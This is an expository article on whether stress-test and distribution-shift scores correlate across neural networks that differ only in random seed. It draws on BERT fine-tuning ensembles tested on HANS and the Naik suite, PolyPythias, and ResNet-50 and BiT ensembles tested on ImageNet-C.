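# How stress-test scores correlate across distribution shifts among models that differ only in random seed

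## What is being measured when identical training runs are compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The training program chooses the starting weights and shuffles the examples at random, and the random seed is the number that determines the results of those random choices. Running the same program on the same data with a new seed produces a network with different weights but usually almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Researchers have trained dozens of such copies, and in a few cases thousands, and have found that copies that perform almost equally well on ordinary data can differ considerably on other kinds of data. This raises the question of whether the copy that does best under one change in the data also does best under another. The answer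 determines whether one extra test is enough to pick out a good copy or each change needs its own test.

### What a seed changes and what it leaves fixed

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) follows the usual practice of fixing the data, the network's architecture, the optimisation algorithm and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the step size, that a person chooses beforehand). The starting weights, the order of the examples and the augmentation (small random alterations to training images) vary between runs. Some training procedures have other sources of randomness. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) lists dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) adds a source that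 no seed controls, which is that software libraries typically run some operations nondeterministically to save time. A user can turn this off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%, but otherwise two runs with the same seed can differ.

The seed determines less in fine-tuning, where an already trained model is trained further on a specific task, because most of the starting weights come from the earlier training. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge et al., 2020) describes two remaining sources of randomness, the initial weights of a new final layer and the order of the data.

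In short training runs, each chance element contributes its own share of the differences between copies. In long runs, Jordan found that varying only the starting weights produced almost as much variation as varying all three elements. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 4,000 runs of 64 passes through the data gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.160 percentage points when all three elements varied, and 0.158 when only the starting weights did. Jordan also multiplied one random weight by 1.001 early in training without changing the seed. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

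A seed is a label for one random draw. Seed 8 is no more similar to seed 7 than to seed 5,000, and a seed that gave a good model under one procedure may not do so if any detail of that procedure changes. Researchers can instead study the seed ensemble, a set of models trained by the same procedure that differ only in random seed, and how scores are distributed across it.

### Ordinary tests and stress tests

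The ordinary test, called the in-distribution test, measures a model on data set aside before training, so the training and test examples come from the same source. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as data from a new camera or another hospital, or blurred photographs. A stress test checks behaviour that the in-distribution test does not.

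The standard classification of stress tests comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A stratified test splits the test data by some attribute and scores each part separately, for example the accuracy of a skin-disease classifier for each skin type. A shifted test measures accuracy on data from a different distribution, such as ImageNet-C, which adds blur, pixelation and other corruptions to standard test photographs. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, such as swapping "he" for "she" in a sentence about a doctor, and records whether the output changes. It needs no correct answers because it compares the model's outputs with each other. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a clinical paper on prostate cancer, uses the same classification.

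Most of the evidence on seeds concerns accuracy under shifts, though nothing prevents one from correlating, say, a subgroup's accuracy with a contrastive score.

### Underspecification, and errors that the data force

Write R(f) for the risk of a model f, that is, its average error on data from the training source, and R_min for the lowest risk that the training procedure can reach. Now collect every model whose risk is as good as the lowest for practical purposes:

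F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where ε is a margin too small to matter. The in-distribution test cannot usefully separate the members of F*. If they behave differently elsewhere, and the procedure does nothing to settle which of them it returns, the procedure is underspecified. The idea is older than deep learning. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, traces it to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many models with about the same minimum error.

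For example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, because every training string satisfied both or neither. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. All 270 networks reached at least 99% on the in-distribution test. The shifted test used only strings with matching counts but wrong nesting, such as "))((", and treated "reject" as the correct answer. About a quarter of the networks got 0%, having learned the counting rule, and about a tenth got 90% or more.

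These 270 networks differ in depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as well as in seed, so they are not a single seed ensemble. The researchers trained fifteen seed combinations for each setting of depth, width and weight decay. Within a setting, changing only the order of the data or only the starting weights could change accuracy on the shifted test by more than 90 points.

Some failures under a shift should appear in every seed, because the error improves accuracy on the training data. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), gives a clear example. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The images are also coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time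 in one half of the training environments, 90% in the other half, and 10% in the test environment. Over ten runs, ordinary training gave accuracies of 87.4 ± 0.2% in the training environments and 17.1 ± 0.6% in the test environment. A network given only grey images scored much higher in the test environment, 73.0%, but lower in training, 73.5%. It lies well outside F*, and any procedure that selects for in-distribution accuracy will reject it.

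D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relies on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. If the marks improve prediction in the training data, training with more seeds will not fix the problem. Fixing it requires different data or a different objective.

Similar behaviour across seeds does not show that the training data allowed only one kind of solution. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. Yet over ten random initialisations the networks consistently relied on colour, for every architecture tried. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' bracket task, every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count. In both cases F* contains models of several kinds, but the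 training method reaches only one of them. A wide spread across seeds is still good evidence of underspecification, once it exceeds what a finite test set would produce by chance.

### Two claims, and a table of five seeds

Two claims about seed ensembles often appear together in the literature. The first, about spread, is that stress-test scores vary widely from seed to seed although in-distribution scores do not. The second, about cross-test correlation, is that a seed's score on one stress test poorly predicts its score on another. The invented figures below illustrate the difference between these claims. They give the percentage accuracy of five copies of an image classifier, with each copy's rank in brackets.

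| Seed | In-distribution test | Blurred photographs | Pixelated photographs | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0 | 62 (4) | 41 (4) | 50 (4) |
| B | 91.1 | 66 (3) | 42 (3) | 60 (1) |
| C | 91.1 | 70 (2) | 44 (2) | 42 (5) |
| D | 91.0 | 58 (5) | 40 (5) | 52 (3) |
| E | 91.2 | 74 (1) | 58 (1) | 56 (2) |

The best and worst seeds differ by 16 to 18 points on each of the three stress tests, but by only 0.2 points on the in-distribution test. The seeds rank in the same order on blur and pixelation, so seed E, the best on blurred photographs, is also the best on pixelated ones. The order changes on line drawings, where seed C is last despite being second on blur. Scores on two stress tests can therefore be strongly or weakly correlated even when both tests have a wide spread.

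A narrow spread is also compatible with either strong or weak correlation. Dividing each score's deviation from its column's average by ten shrinks the range on blurred photographs from 16 points to 1.6 and the range on drawings from 18 to 1.8, but it doesn't change the ranks or the correlations between columns.

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this kind of agreement. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no tendency either way) to −1 (reversed order). With n models and no ties, one takes the difference d between each model's two ranks and computes

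ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For blur and line drawings, the differences are 0 for seed A, 2 for B, −3 for C, 2 for D and −1 for E. Their squares add up to 18. With n = 5, ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24) = 0.1. For blur and pixelation, every difference is 0, so ρ = 1.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. It multiplies each model's deviation from the average on one test by its deviation on the other, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. It equals 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. For blur and pixelation, the products add up to 156 and the sums of squares are 160 and 220, so r = 156/√35,200 ≈ 0.83, even though the models rank in the same order on both tests. The correlation is below 1 because seed E leads the next model by 4 points on blur but by 14 on pixelation.

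The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients matters for seed ensembles because a training run occasionally fails. One model that does very badly on every test can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the other models show no pattern. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* demonstrates this with 100 unrelated pairs of numbers and one added outlier. Pearson's coefficient rises as the outlier moves away, while Spearman's does not depend on the distance. Several outliers together inflate both. Unfortunately, D'Amour and colleagues' 2020 text calls its correlations between image tests Pearson's in one place and Spearman's in another.

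Real ensembles show agreement too. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on image models fine-tuned to judge whether two shapes are the same, with five seeds per configuration that differed only in how the data was batched. In the two configurations that generalised best, one or two seeds did much worse than the rest on all three shifted test sets, so any one of those tests would have identified the weak seeds. In other configurations, a gap of this kind appeared on only one or two of the test sets, so agreement between tests evidently has to be measured case by case.

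### The general protocol

D'Amour and colleagues used much the same procedure in every field they studied, and most later work follows a similar one. The experimenter designs stress tests for properties that matter in use, trains the model repeatedly with only the seed changed, and confirms that the copies score nearly the same on the in-distribution test. This check is essential because if some copies were worse overall, that alone would explain their poor stress scores, and it would raise the correlation between any two tests.

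Every copy is then evaluated on every stress test, and the comparison has three parts. The first is how much scores vary across seeds on a stress test compared with the in-distribution test. In the invented table, the standard deviation across seeds is 6.3 points on blurred photographs and 0.08 on the in-distribution test, a ratio of about 75. Such a ratio can mislead because part of any spread is sampling noise, which is greater on smaller test sets.

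The next thing being measured is predictability, or whether a copy's in-distribution score, or its score on one stress test, indicates how it will do on another. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) draw each of fifty image classifiers as a line across several corruption tests and highlight one in black. That line's height on one test is a poor guide to its height on the next. A single line chosen for display can only illustrate the point, and establishing it would take the correlation over all fifty.

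The last kind of difference is systematic: whether the copies arrive at their answers in different ways. Two copies can have equal accuracy on a stress test but make different mistakes, and a copy can depend on a particular cue across many inputs. Some fine-tuned language models, for example, rely more or less heavily on the association between gender and occupation depending on the seed. To detect such differences, the experimenter has to examine individual predictions as well as the total score.

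## Language models fine-tuned many times from the same starting point

The most detailed evidence on seeds in language processing comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Most of the experiments used a version with about 110 million weights, which is tiny by present standards, and larger instruction-following models have since replaced BERT for most purposes. BERT needed fine-tuning for each task, but a run took only a few hours on one graphics processor. The experiments remain useful because researchers could therefore fine-tune a hundred copies of one model and put them through several stress tests.

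### Natural language inference and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a large collection of labelled pairs from several kinds of speech and writing. For example, it labels the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" as a contradiction.

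A model can score well on MNLI without working out who did what to whom, because a hypothesis that repeats the words of the premise usually follows from it. The HANS test set targets three such shortcuts with pairs on which they fail.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A pair on which the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
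| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise implies any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

For each shortcut, HANS also has pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. That makes six categories, each with five sentence patterns. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. A model that always follows a shortcut scores close to 100% on the entailment pairs and close to 0% on the non-entailment pairs.

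### One hundred copies from one pretraining run

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed determined only the initial weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples.

On 9,815 MNLI sentence pairs held out from training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 sentence pairs and wrong on 526.

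HANS gave a different picture, but only in places. The figures below are percentages of correct answers over the 100 copies.

| HANS category | Correct answer | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
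| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Most of the variation between seeds is in one category, the lexical-overlap pairs for which the right answer is non-entailment. Within that category, the spread depends on the sentence pattern. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. When the premise was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers"), no copy got more than 4% right.

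The category averages also hide some variation. Scores on non-entailed constituent pairs ranged over only 21 points as a group, but scores on one pattern within the group ranged from 14% to 70%. An example of this pattern is "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran".

How widely scores spread across seeds therefore depends on both the model and the test. When every copy follows the shortcut, or every copy avoids it, scores cluster near 0% or 100% and have little room to vary. The passive sentences are a severe stress test that BERT fails, but its scores on them don't distinguish one seed from another. Such a test is also useless for measuring correlation with other tests, because its scores barely vary across seeds.

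McCoy and colleagues reported how much scores varied within each category, but not how scores in different categories correlated. They published the weights of all 100 copies, which later allowed other researchers to calculate the correlations. Zhou and colleagues, working at the same time, covered twelve datasets and three models but had only ten copies of each.

### Five pretraining runs and a matrix of correlations

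*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* varied the pretraining seed as well. The researchers pretrained BERT five times from different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints 20 times on MNLI. This again gave 100 models, whose MNLI accuracies differed by no more than about a percentage point.

Besides HANS, the experiment used a suite of stress tests that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues had built in 2018, mostly by altering MNLI pairs. The antonym test replaces a word with its opposite, and the spelling test misspells a word. The word-overlap test adds the tautology "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true" instead. The length-mismatch test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. Each of these tests has a matched version, with sentences from the same genres as the MNLI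 training data, and a mismatched version, with sentences from other genres.

D'Amour and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between every two tests over the 100 models.

| Scores compared | Correlation over 100 models |
|---|---|
| HANS with each other stress test | about −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Negation with word overlap | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Antonym, matched with mismatched | 0.8 |
| Spelling, matched with mismatched | 0.8 |
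| Length mismatch, matched with mismatched | 0.3 |
| MNLI accuracy with spelling | about 0.4 |
| MNLI accuracy with matched length mismatch | 0.33 |

The HANS row is the clearest evidence in language processing that scores on different stress tests correlate weakly. At a correlation of 0.2, a straight-line fit to one set of ranks accounts for only 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in the other. Someone who picked the best of these models on HANS would therefore have learned almost nothing about how it handled antonyms or misspellings.

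Correlations are higher between more similar tests. The negation and word overlap tests both add an irrelevant truism to the hypothesis, and a model that ignores one truism will plausibly ignore another. Scores on the antonym and spelling tests also correlate strongly, at 0.8, when only the genre of the sentences changes. This is unsurprising for such a mild shift, but it shows that a model's antonym score doesn't depend mostly on which sentences the test happened to contain. Noise in the antonym test therefore can't explain its low correlation with HANS.

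The two versions of the length mismatch test, by contrast, correlate at only 0.3, so a model's rank on one poorly predicts its rank on the other. We can therefore learn little from weak correlations between length mismatch and unrelated tests.

Accuracy on MNLI itself also predicted most stress-test scores poorly. The exceptions were the spelling test, with a correlation of about 0.4, and the matched length-mismatch test, with a correlation of 0.33, possibly because a pair with one misspelled word or some padding in the premise is still essentially an MNLI pair. Even on the spelling test, MNLI accuracy accounted for only about 16% of the variation in rank.

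### What five families do to a correlation

The 100 models in this matrix fall into five groups of 20, and the models in each group were fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint. If one checkpoint happens to handle misspellings well, all 20 models fine-tuned from it may too, so the 100 models are not independent draws.

D'Amour and colleagues measured this family resemblance with an F statistic. Their text words the ratio both ways round, in one place as variation between pretraining runs divided by variation within them and in another place as the reverse. The standard definition puts the between-family variation on top, and that is the only reading under which a large F means that pretraining matters. For five families of 20,

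F = [20 Σₖ (mₖ − m)² / 4] / [Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢₖ − mₖ)² / 95]

where xᵢₖ is the score of model i in family k, mₖ is the average of that family and m is the average of all 100 models. If the pretraining seed had no effect, F would be close to 1 and would exceed about 2.5 only one time in twenty. The researchers found substantial differences between some of the checkpoints that persisted after fine-tuning, on the stress tests in particular.

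F can be converted into s, the share of a test's seed spread that comes from the pretraining run:

s ≈ (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20).

An F of 5 gives a share of about 17%, and an F of 20 gives about 49%.

A correlation over all 100 models then blends two quantities that may have nothing to do with each other. Let r_between be the correlation between the family effects on two tests, and r_within the correlation among models of the same family. For Pearson's coefficient, and roughly for Spearman's,

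r_pooled = √(s₁s₂) · r_between + √((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)) · r_within

where s₁ and s₂ are the pretraining shares of the two tests. Suppose both shares are one half. If the family effects correlate at 0.9 and there is no correlation at all within families, the pooled figure is 0.45, which is about the size of the correlation between negation and word overlap. If the two components are −0.6 and 0.6, they cancel, and the pooled figure is zero although each component is strong. Neither pattern is known to be present in the data. The point is that a table of pooled correlations cannot exclude them.

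A developer who downloads one pretrained checkpoint and fine-tunes it 20 times needs to know r_within. A laboratory that pretrains several models from scratch is also choosing among families, so it needs to know the between-family correlation as well.

Families also make the correlations less certain than a sample of 100 suggests. When two tests are really unrelated, the variance of their correlation over N models in families of size m is approximately

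(1/N) · (1 + (m − 1) s₁s₂).

With N = 100 and m = 20, shares of 17% on both tests reduce the effective sample to about 65 models, and shares of 49% reduce it to about 18. Chance alone would usually produce correlations within ±0.20 of zero for 100 independent models, ±0.24 for an effective sample of 65, and ±0.47 for one of 18. In the worst case, then, the correlation between negation and word overlap could be due to chance in which five checkpoints the researchers trained. The correlations of 0.8 are too large to be explained by chance under any of these assumptions. The low HANS correlations are what one would expect if the tests were unrelated, but with an effective sample of 18, a moderate correlation could also have gone undetected.

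Subtracting each family's average from its members' scores and correlating the remainders would estimate r_within from nearly the full sample. Correlating the five family averages would estimate r_between poorly, because a correlation over five points has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Gender associations as a second example

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five checkpoints on two other tasks and used contrastive tests to measure how much the resulting models relied on associations between gender and occupation.

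In the first task, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The researchers compared the rating for "A woman is walking" and "A nurse is walking" with the rating for "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking". A model with no gender association for nurses should give the same rating both times. They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics. This correlation is a single number for each model, and it is high if the model's associations follow the make-up of the workforce.

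In the sentence similarity task, the models' association with labour statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while their performance on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In the other task, where a model decides which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, the association ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and ordinary accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5%. The strength of the association was only weakly correlated with ordinary performance, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns.

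The pretraining seed also affected these results, even after fine-tuning on new data. Models from the same checkpoint clustered together, especially in the pronoun task, and some clusters had visibly stronger gender associations than others.

These results are good evidence that stress-test scores vary widely and are only weakly related to scores on the ordinary test. They don't directly show whether one stress test predicts another. The sentence-similarity models and the pronoun models came from separate fine-tuning runs, so no set of 100 models has scores on both gender tests. The two tasks share only the five checkpoints, which are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. The same limit applies to a further experiment in which the researchers ran the five checkpoints, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, a collection of sentences about social stereotypes.

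### Two regions of the loss landscape

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the weights of the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had published, to look for the reason that training runs starting from the same pretrained weights score so differently on HANS.

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, a measure of a model's error. If every possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its altitude, training is a descent into a valley. To find out whether two trained models lie in the same valley, one can walk in a straight line from one to the other. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, every point on the line is a mixture

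αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1,

and each mixture is itself a network whose loss on MNLI one can measure. The height of the barrier between the two models is the largest amount by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the same mixture of the two models' losses:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }.

Juneja and colleagues used a stricter version called the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. They calculated it for pairs of the 100 models and used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into two groups. The clustering used only losses on MNLI, not on HANS.

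The models fell into a group of 88 and a group of 12. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. All 12 models in the smaller group were at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average, which puts the best of them at roughly 16%. The two groups therefore behave differently, and the researchers describe this as a difference in strategy, with models in the larger group sensitive to a sentence's grammatical structure and models in the smaller group treating the sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

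The split between the two regions accounts for about 29% of the variance in scores across seeds, as calculated from each group's size, average and standard deviation. The rest is variation among models in the same region. Within the larger region, scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with about 12 for all 100 models. The researchers note that the relation is gradual, with models near the boundary showing intermediate behavior.

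The two groups also differed slightly on the ordinary test. The larger group averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the smaller group 83.9%, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations. Discarding the lowest MNLI scorers would therefore have removed many of the bag-of-words models too.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located where in the network the models differ. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs and built hybrids by feeding the early layers of one model into the later layers of another. When the first model supplied only early layers, the hybrid did about as well on MNLI as an intact model. Once the first model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, hybrids of a good and a bad model lost accuracy, while hybrids of two good or two bad models did not. The models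 evidently process a sentence in much the same way until the last few layers.

### Does the split predict scores on other tests?

A model's region predicts its scores in different directions on different kinds of HANS pairs, so the two regions do not simply separate generally better models from generally worse ones. Models that did poorly on the subsequence pairs tended to be in the bag-of-words region, though the pattern was much weaker than for lexical overlap. On the constituent pairs, the models that did well tended to be in that region instead.

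Juneja and colleagues suggest that the reversal makes sense because a model can use the constituent shortcut only if it recognises that "the artist slept" is a complete clause inside a longer sentence. A model that is poor at recognising clauses avoids the error only because it cannot use the shortcut. Consistent with this, they found that models with high scores on the non-entailed constituent pairs tended to do worse on MNLI and on most of the other parts of HANS, so a high stress-test score can be a sign of a weaker model.

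*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* reports correlations among MNLI accuracy and scores on the six HANS categories for 100 models. All the models come from one pretraining run, so the mixing that affects the five-family matrix does not affect these correlations. The coefficients range from −0.53 to 0.78, so they are not all weak. For example, models that scored higher on the subsequence pairs also tended to score higher on the lexical-overlap pairs.

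Some of the correlations are close to automatic. For each of the three shortcuts, models that did better where the right answer was non-entailment did worse where it was entailment. A model biased towards predicting non-entailment will score higher on the first kind of pair and lower on the second, even if it can't process the grammar of either. These negative correlations are therefore evidence about the model's threshold for predicting entailment, which is much less interesting than how well it handles grammar. They also show why a single average over HANS can be misleading, since gains in one category partly cancel losses in another.

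Results from two further tasks are mixed on whether a model's region is related to its stress score. The researchers fine-tuned BERT 100 times to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora, then tested the models on a shifted set of question pairs that share most of their words but in a different order. The models again fell into two groups. The groups' F1 scores, a measure that penalises both missed duplicates and false alarms, were 43.6 and 42.4 on the shifted test, and 87.9 and 87.2 on the ordinary one. Relative to the spread within the larger group, the regions separated the models more sharply on the ordinary test, with a gap of 7 standard deviations, than on the shifted test, with a gap of 2.4.

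The other task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Of 48 models, 47 lay in one region. The remaining model had the best score on sentences from unfamiliar sources but an average score on sentences from familiar ones. A single model is only anecdotal evidence, but its advantage would not have shown up on the ordinary test.

The split into two regions may also be particular to one model. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did much better on the lexical-overlap pairs, and its fine-tuned copies did not form clear clusters. In a larger version of BERT, the barriers between fine-tuned copies disappeared. Training the final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest also largely removed the clusters in ordinary BERT. These findings suggest that some of the disagreement among BERT's copies came from a modest model and a rough fine-tuning recipe, so there's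 no reason to expect the same figures from a current system.

### Repeated pretraining

Measuring the effect of a seed that sets all the starting weights requires repeating the pretraining, which is expensive. A few groups have done it. The MultiBERTs are 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT. Another suite contains ten pretraining runs of GPT-2, an early text generator, in two sizes. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten copies of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model in 2024 but have not released them.

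*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the training program packed documents into batches. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was broadly consistent across seeds, but models with similar accuracy often got different questions right. By the end of training, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical answers.

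Van der Wal and colleagues do not report correlations between tests across seeds in their main analysis. One of their published figures does, however, allow an estimate. For each size, they took accuracy on four tests: two sets of science questions, one of questions about everyday physical situations, and one in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. They rescaled each test to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the ten seeds, averaged the four rescaled scores of each seed, and gave the variance of that average. If r̄ is the average correlation between two of the four tests, then

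variance of the average = (1 + 3r̄) / 4.

Four unrelated tests would give 0.25, and four tests that ranked and spaced the seeds identically would give 1. Solving for r̄ gives the last column below.

| Model size (weights) | Published variance | Implied average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 31 million | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 70 million | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 160 million | 0.58 | 0.44 |
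| 410 million | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These correlations are much higher than those between HANS and the other BERT tests. For the largest model, however, outliers from failed training inflate the correlation. Two of its ten runs had sudden jumps in the loss, and one of those two has an average score of −2.80, close to −3, the lowest score possible with ten runs. The other eight runs have average scores between 0.29 and 0.49.

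The four smaller sizes had no such outliers, and their correlations are still moderate to strong. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate, since a single correlation of 0.5 over ten models is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. Averaging over six pairs of tests narrows that range somewhat. Unlike the BERT tests, these are general benchmarks of ability. Nobody first selected the seeds for equal performance on the pretraining data, so differences in overall quality may have raised the correlations, whereas the BERT copies were nearly equal on MNLI.

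## Image classifiers retrained on the same photographs

Most of the BERT experiments varied only the fine-tuning seed. A small image classifier takes only hours to train from scratch, so researchers can train many copies and let the seed determine all of the starting weights in each. Because no two copies start from the same pretrained model, the standard formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation apply.

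Most of the evidence comes from two experiments. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks and tested them mainly on artificially damaged photographs. Jordan trained 1,000 smaller networks and tested them on new collections of images.

### ImageNet and its variants

Both experiments used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them animals or household objects. Its validation set, a further 50,000 photographs, serves as the in-distribution test.

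*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to the same 50,000 validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Noise scatters random specks over the picture. Blur includes motion blur and the effect of an unfocused lens. Weather covers snow, frost, fog and brightness changes, and digital covers pixelation, contrast changes, compression artefacts and elastic distortion. Each strength has 750,000 images, the number that *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives for the strongest level.

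Training a model on these corruptions would make it look more robust than it is, so the benchmark's designers advise against it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a later paper on the benchmark, describes one spare corruption per family that developers can use for tuning, such as speckle noise for the noise family and Gaussian blur for the blur family. Developers who used the spare blur to choose among seeds would be assuming that a seed's score on one kind of blur predicts its score on the others.

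The other four test sets contain new images:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs that its makers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions, from odd angles and in unexpected rooms.
- ImageNet-R (for "renditions") has paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet categories.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.

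### Fifty networks and four corruptions

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2015, 50 times with only the seed changed. For a second ensemble, they fine-tuned BiT (Big Transfer) 30 times on ImageNet. BiT is a larger network that Google had pretrained on 300 million images. The 30 runs also drew their initial weights from different distributions, so they are not strictly a seed ensemble. All 30 started from the same pretrained model, and a second pretraining run might have led to different results.

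The table gives percentage accuracy on clean photographs, on four heavily corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet.

| Test | ResNet-50 mean | ResNet-50 standard deviation | BiT mean | BiT standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
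| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The standard deviation of the ResNet-50 scores is about 24 times as large on pixelated photographs as on clean ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 seeds will typically differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and half a point on clean ones. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), David Picard found a similar range on clean ImageNet, about 0.5 points across 50 seeds of fine-tuned networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points.

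D'Amour and Heller describe the variation on some corruptions as orders of magnitude larger than on the standard test. That holds for pixelation, the most extreme case, if one compares variances: the standard deviation is 24 times that on the standard test, so the variance is 576 times as large. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation is seven or eight times the standard-test figure on contrast and motion blur, three times on brightness, and twice on ObjectNet.

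Models that differ only in seed can score similarly on a hard test, as they do on the passive sentences in HANS. ResNet-50 does nearly as badly on ObjectNet as on pixelated images, but its scores vary about a twelfth as much between seeds on ObjectNet.

Accuracy varies most between seeds on pixelation for ResNet-50 and on contrast for BiT. One reason may be that ResNet-50 classifies only 9.1% of the altered-contrast images correctly, which leaves its scores little room to fall, whereas BiT classifies 46.2% correctly. But that explanation doesn't fit motion blur, where BiT's average accuracy is five times as high as ResNet-50's and the two spreads are almost the same. A developer therefore can't assume that the corruptions most sensitive to seed in one network will also be the most sensitive in another.

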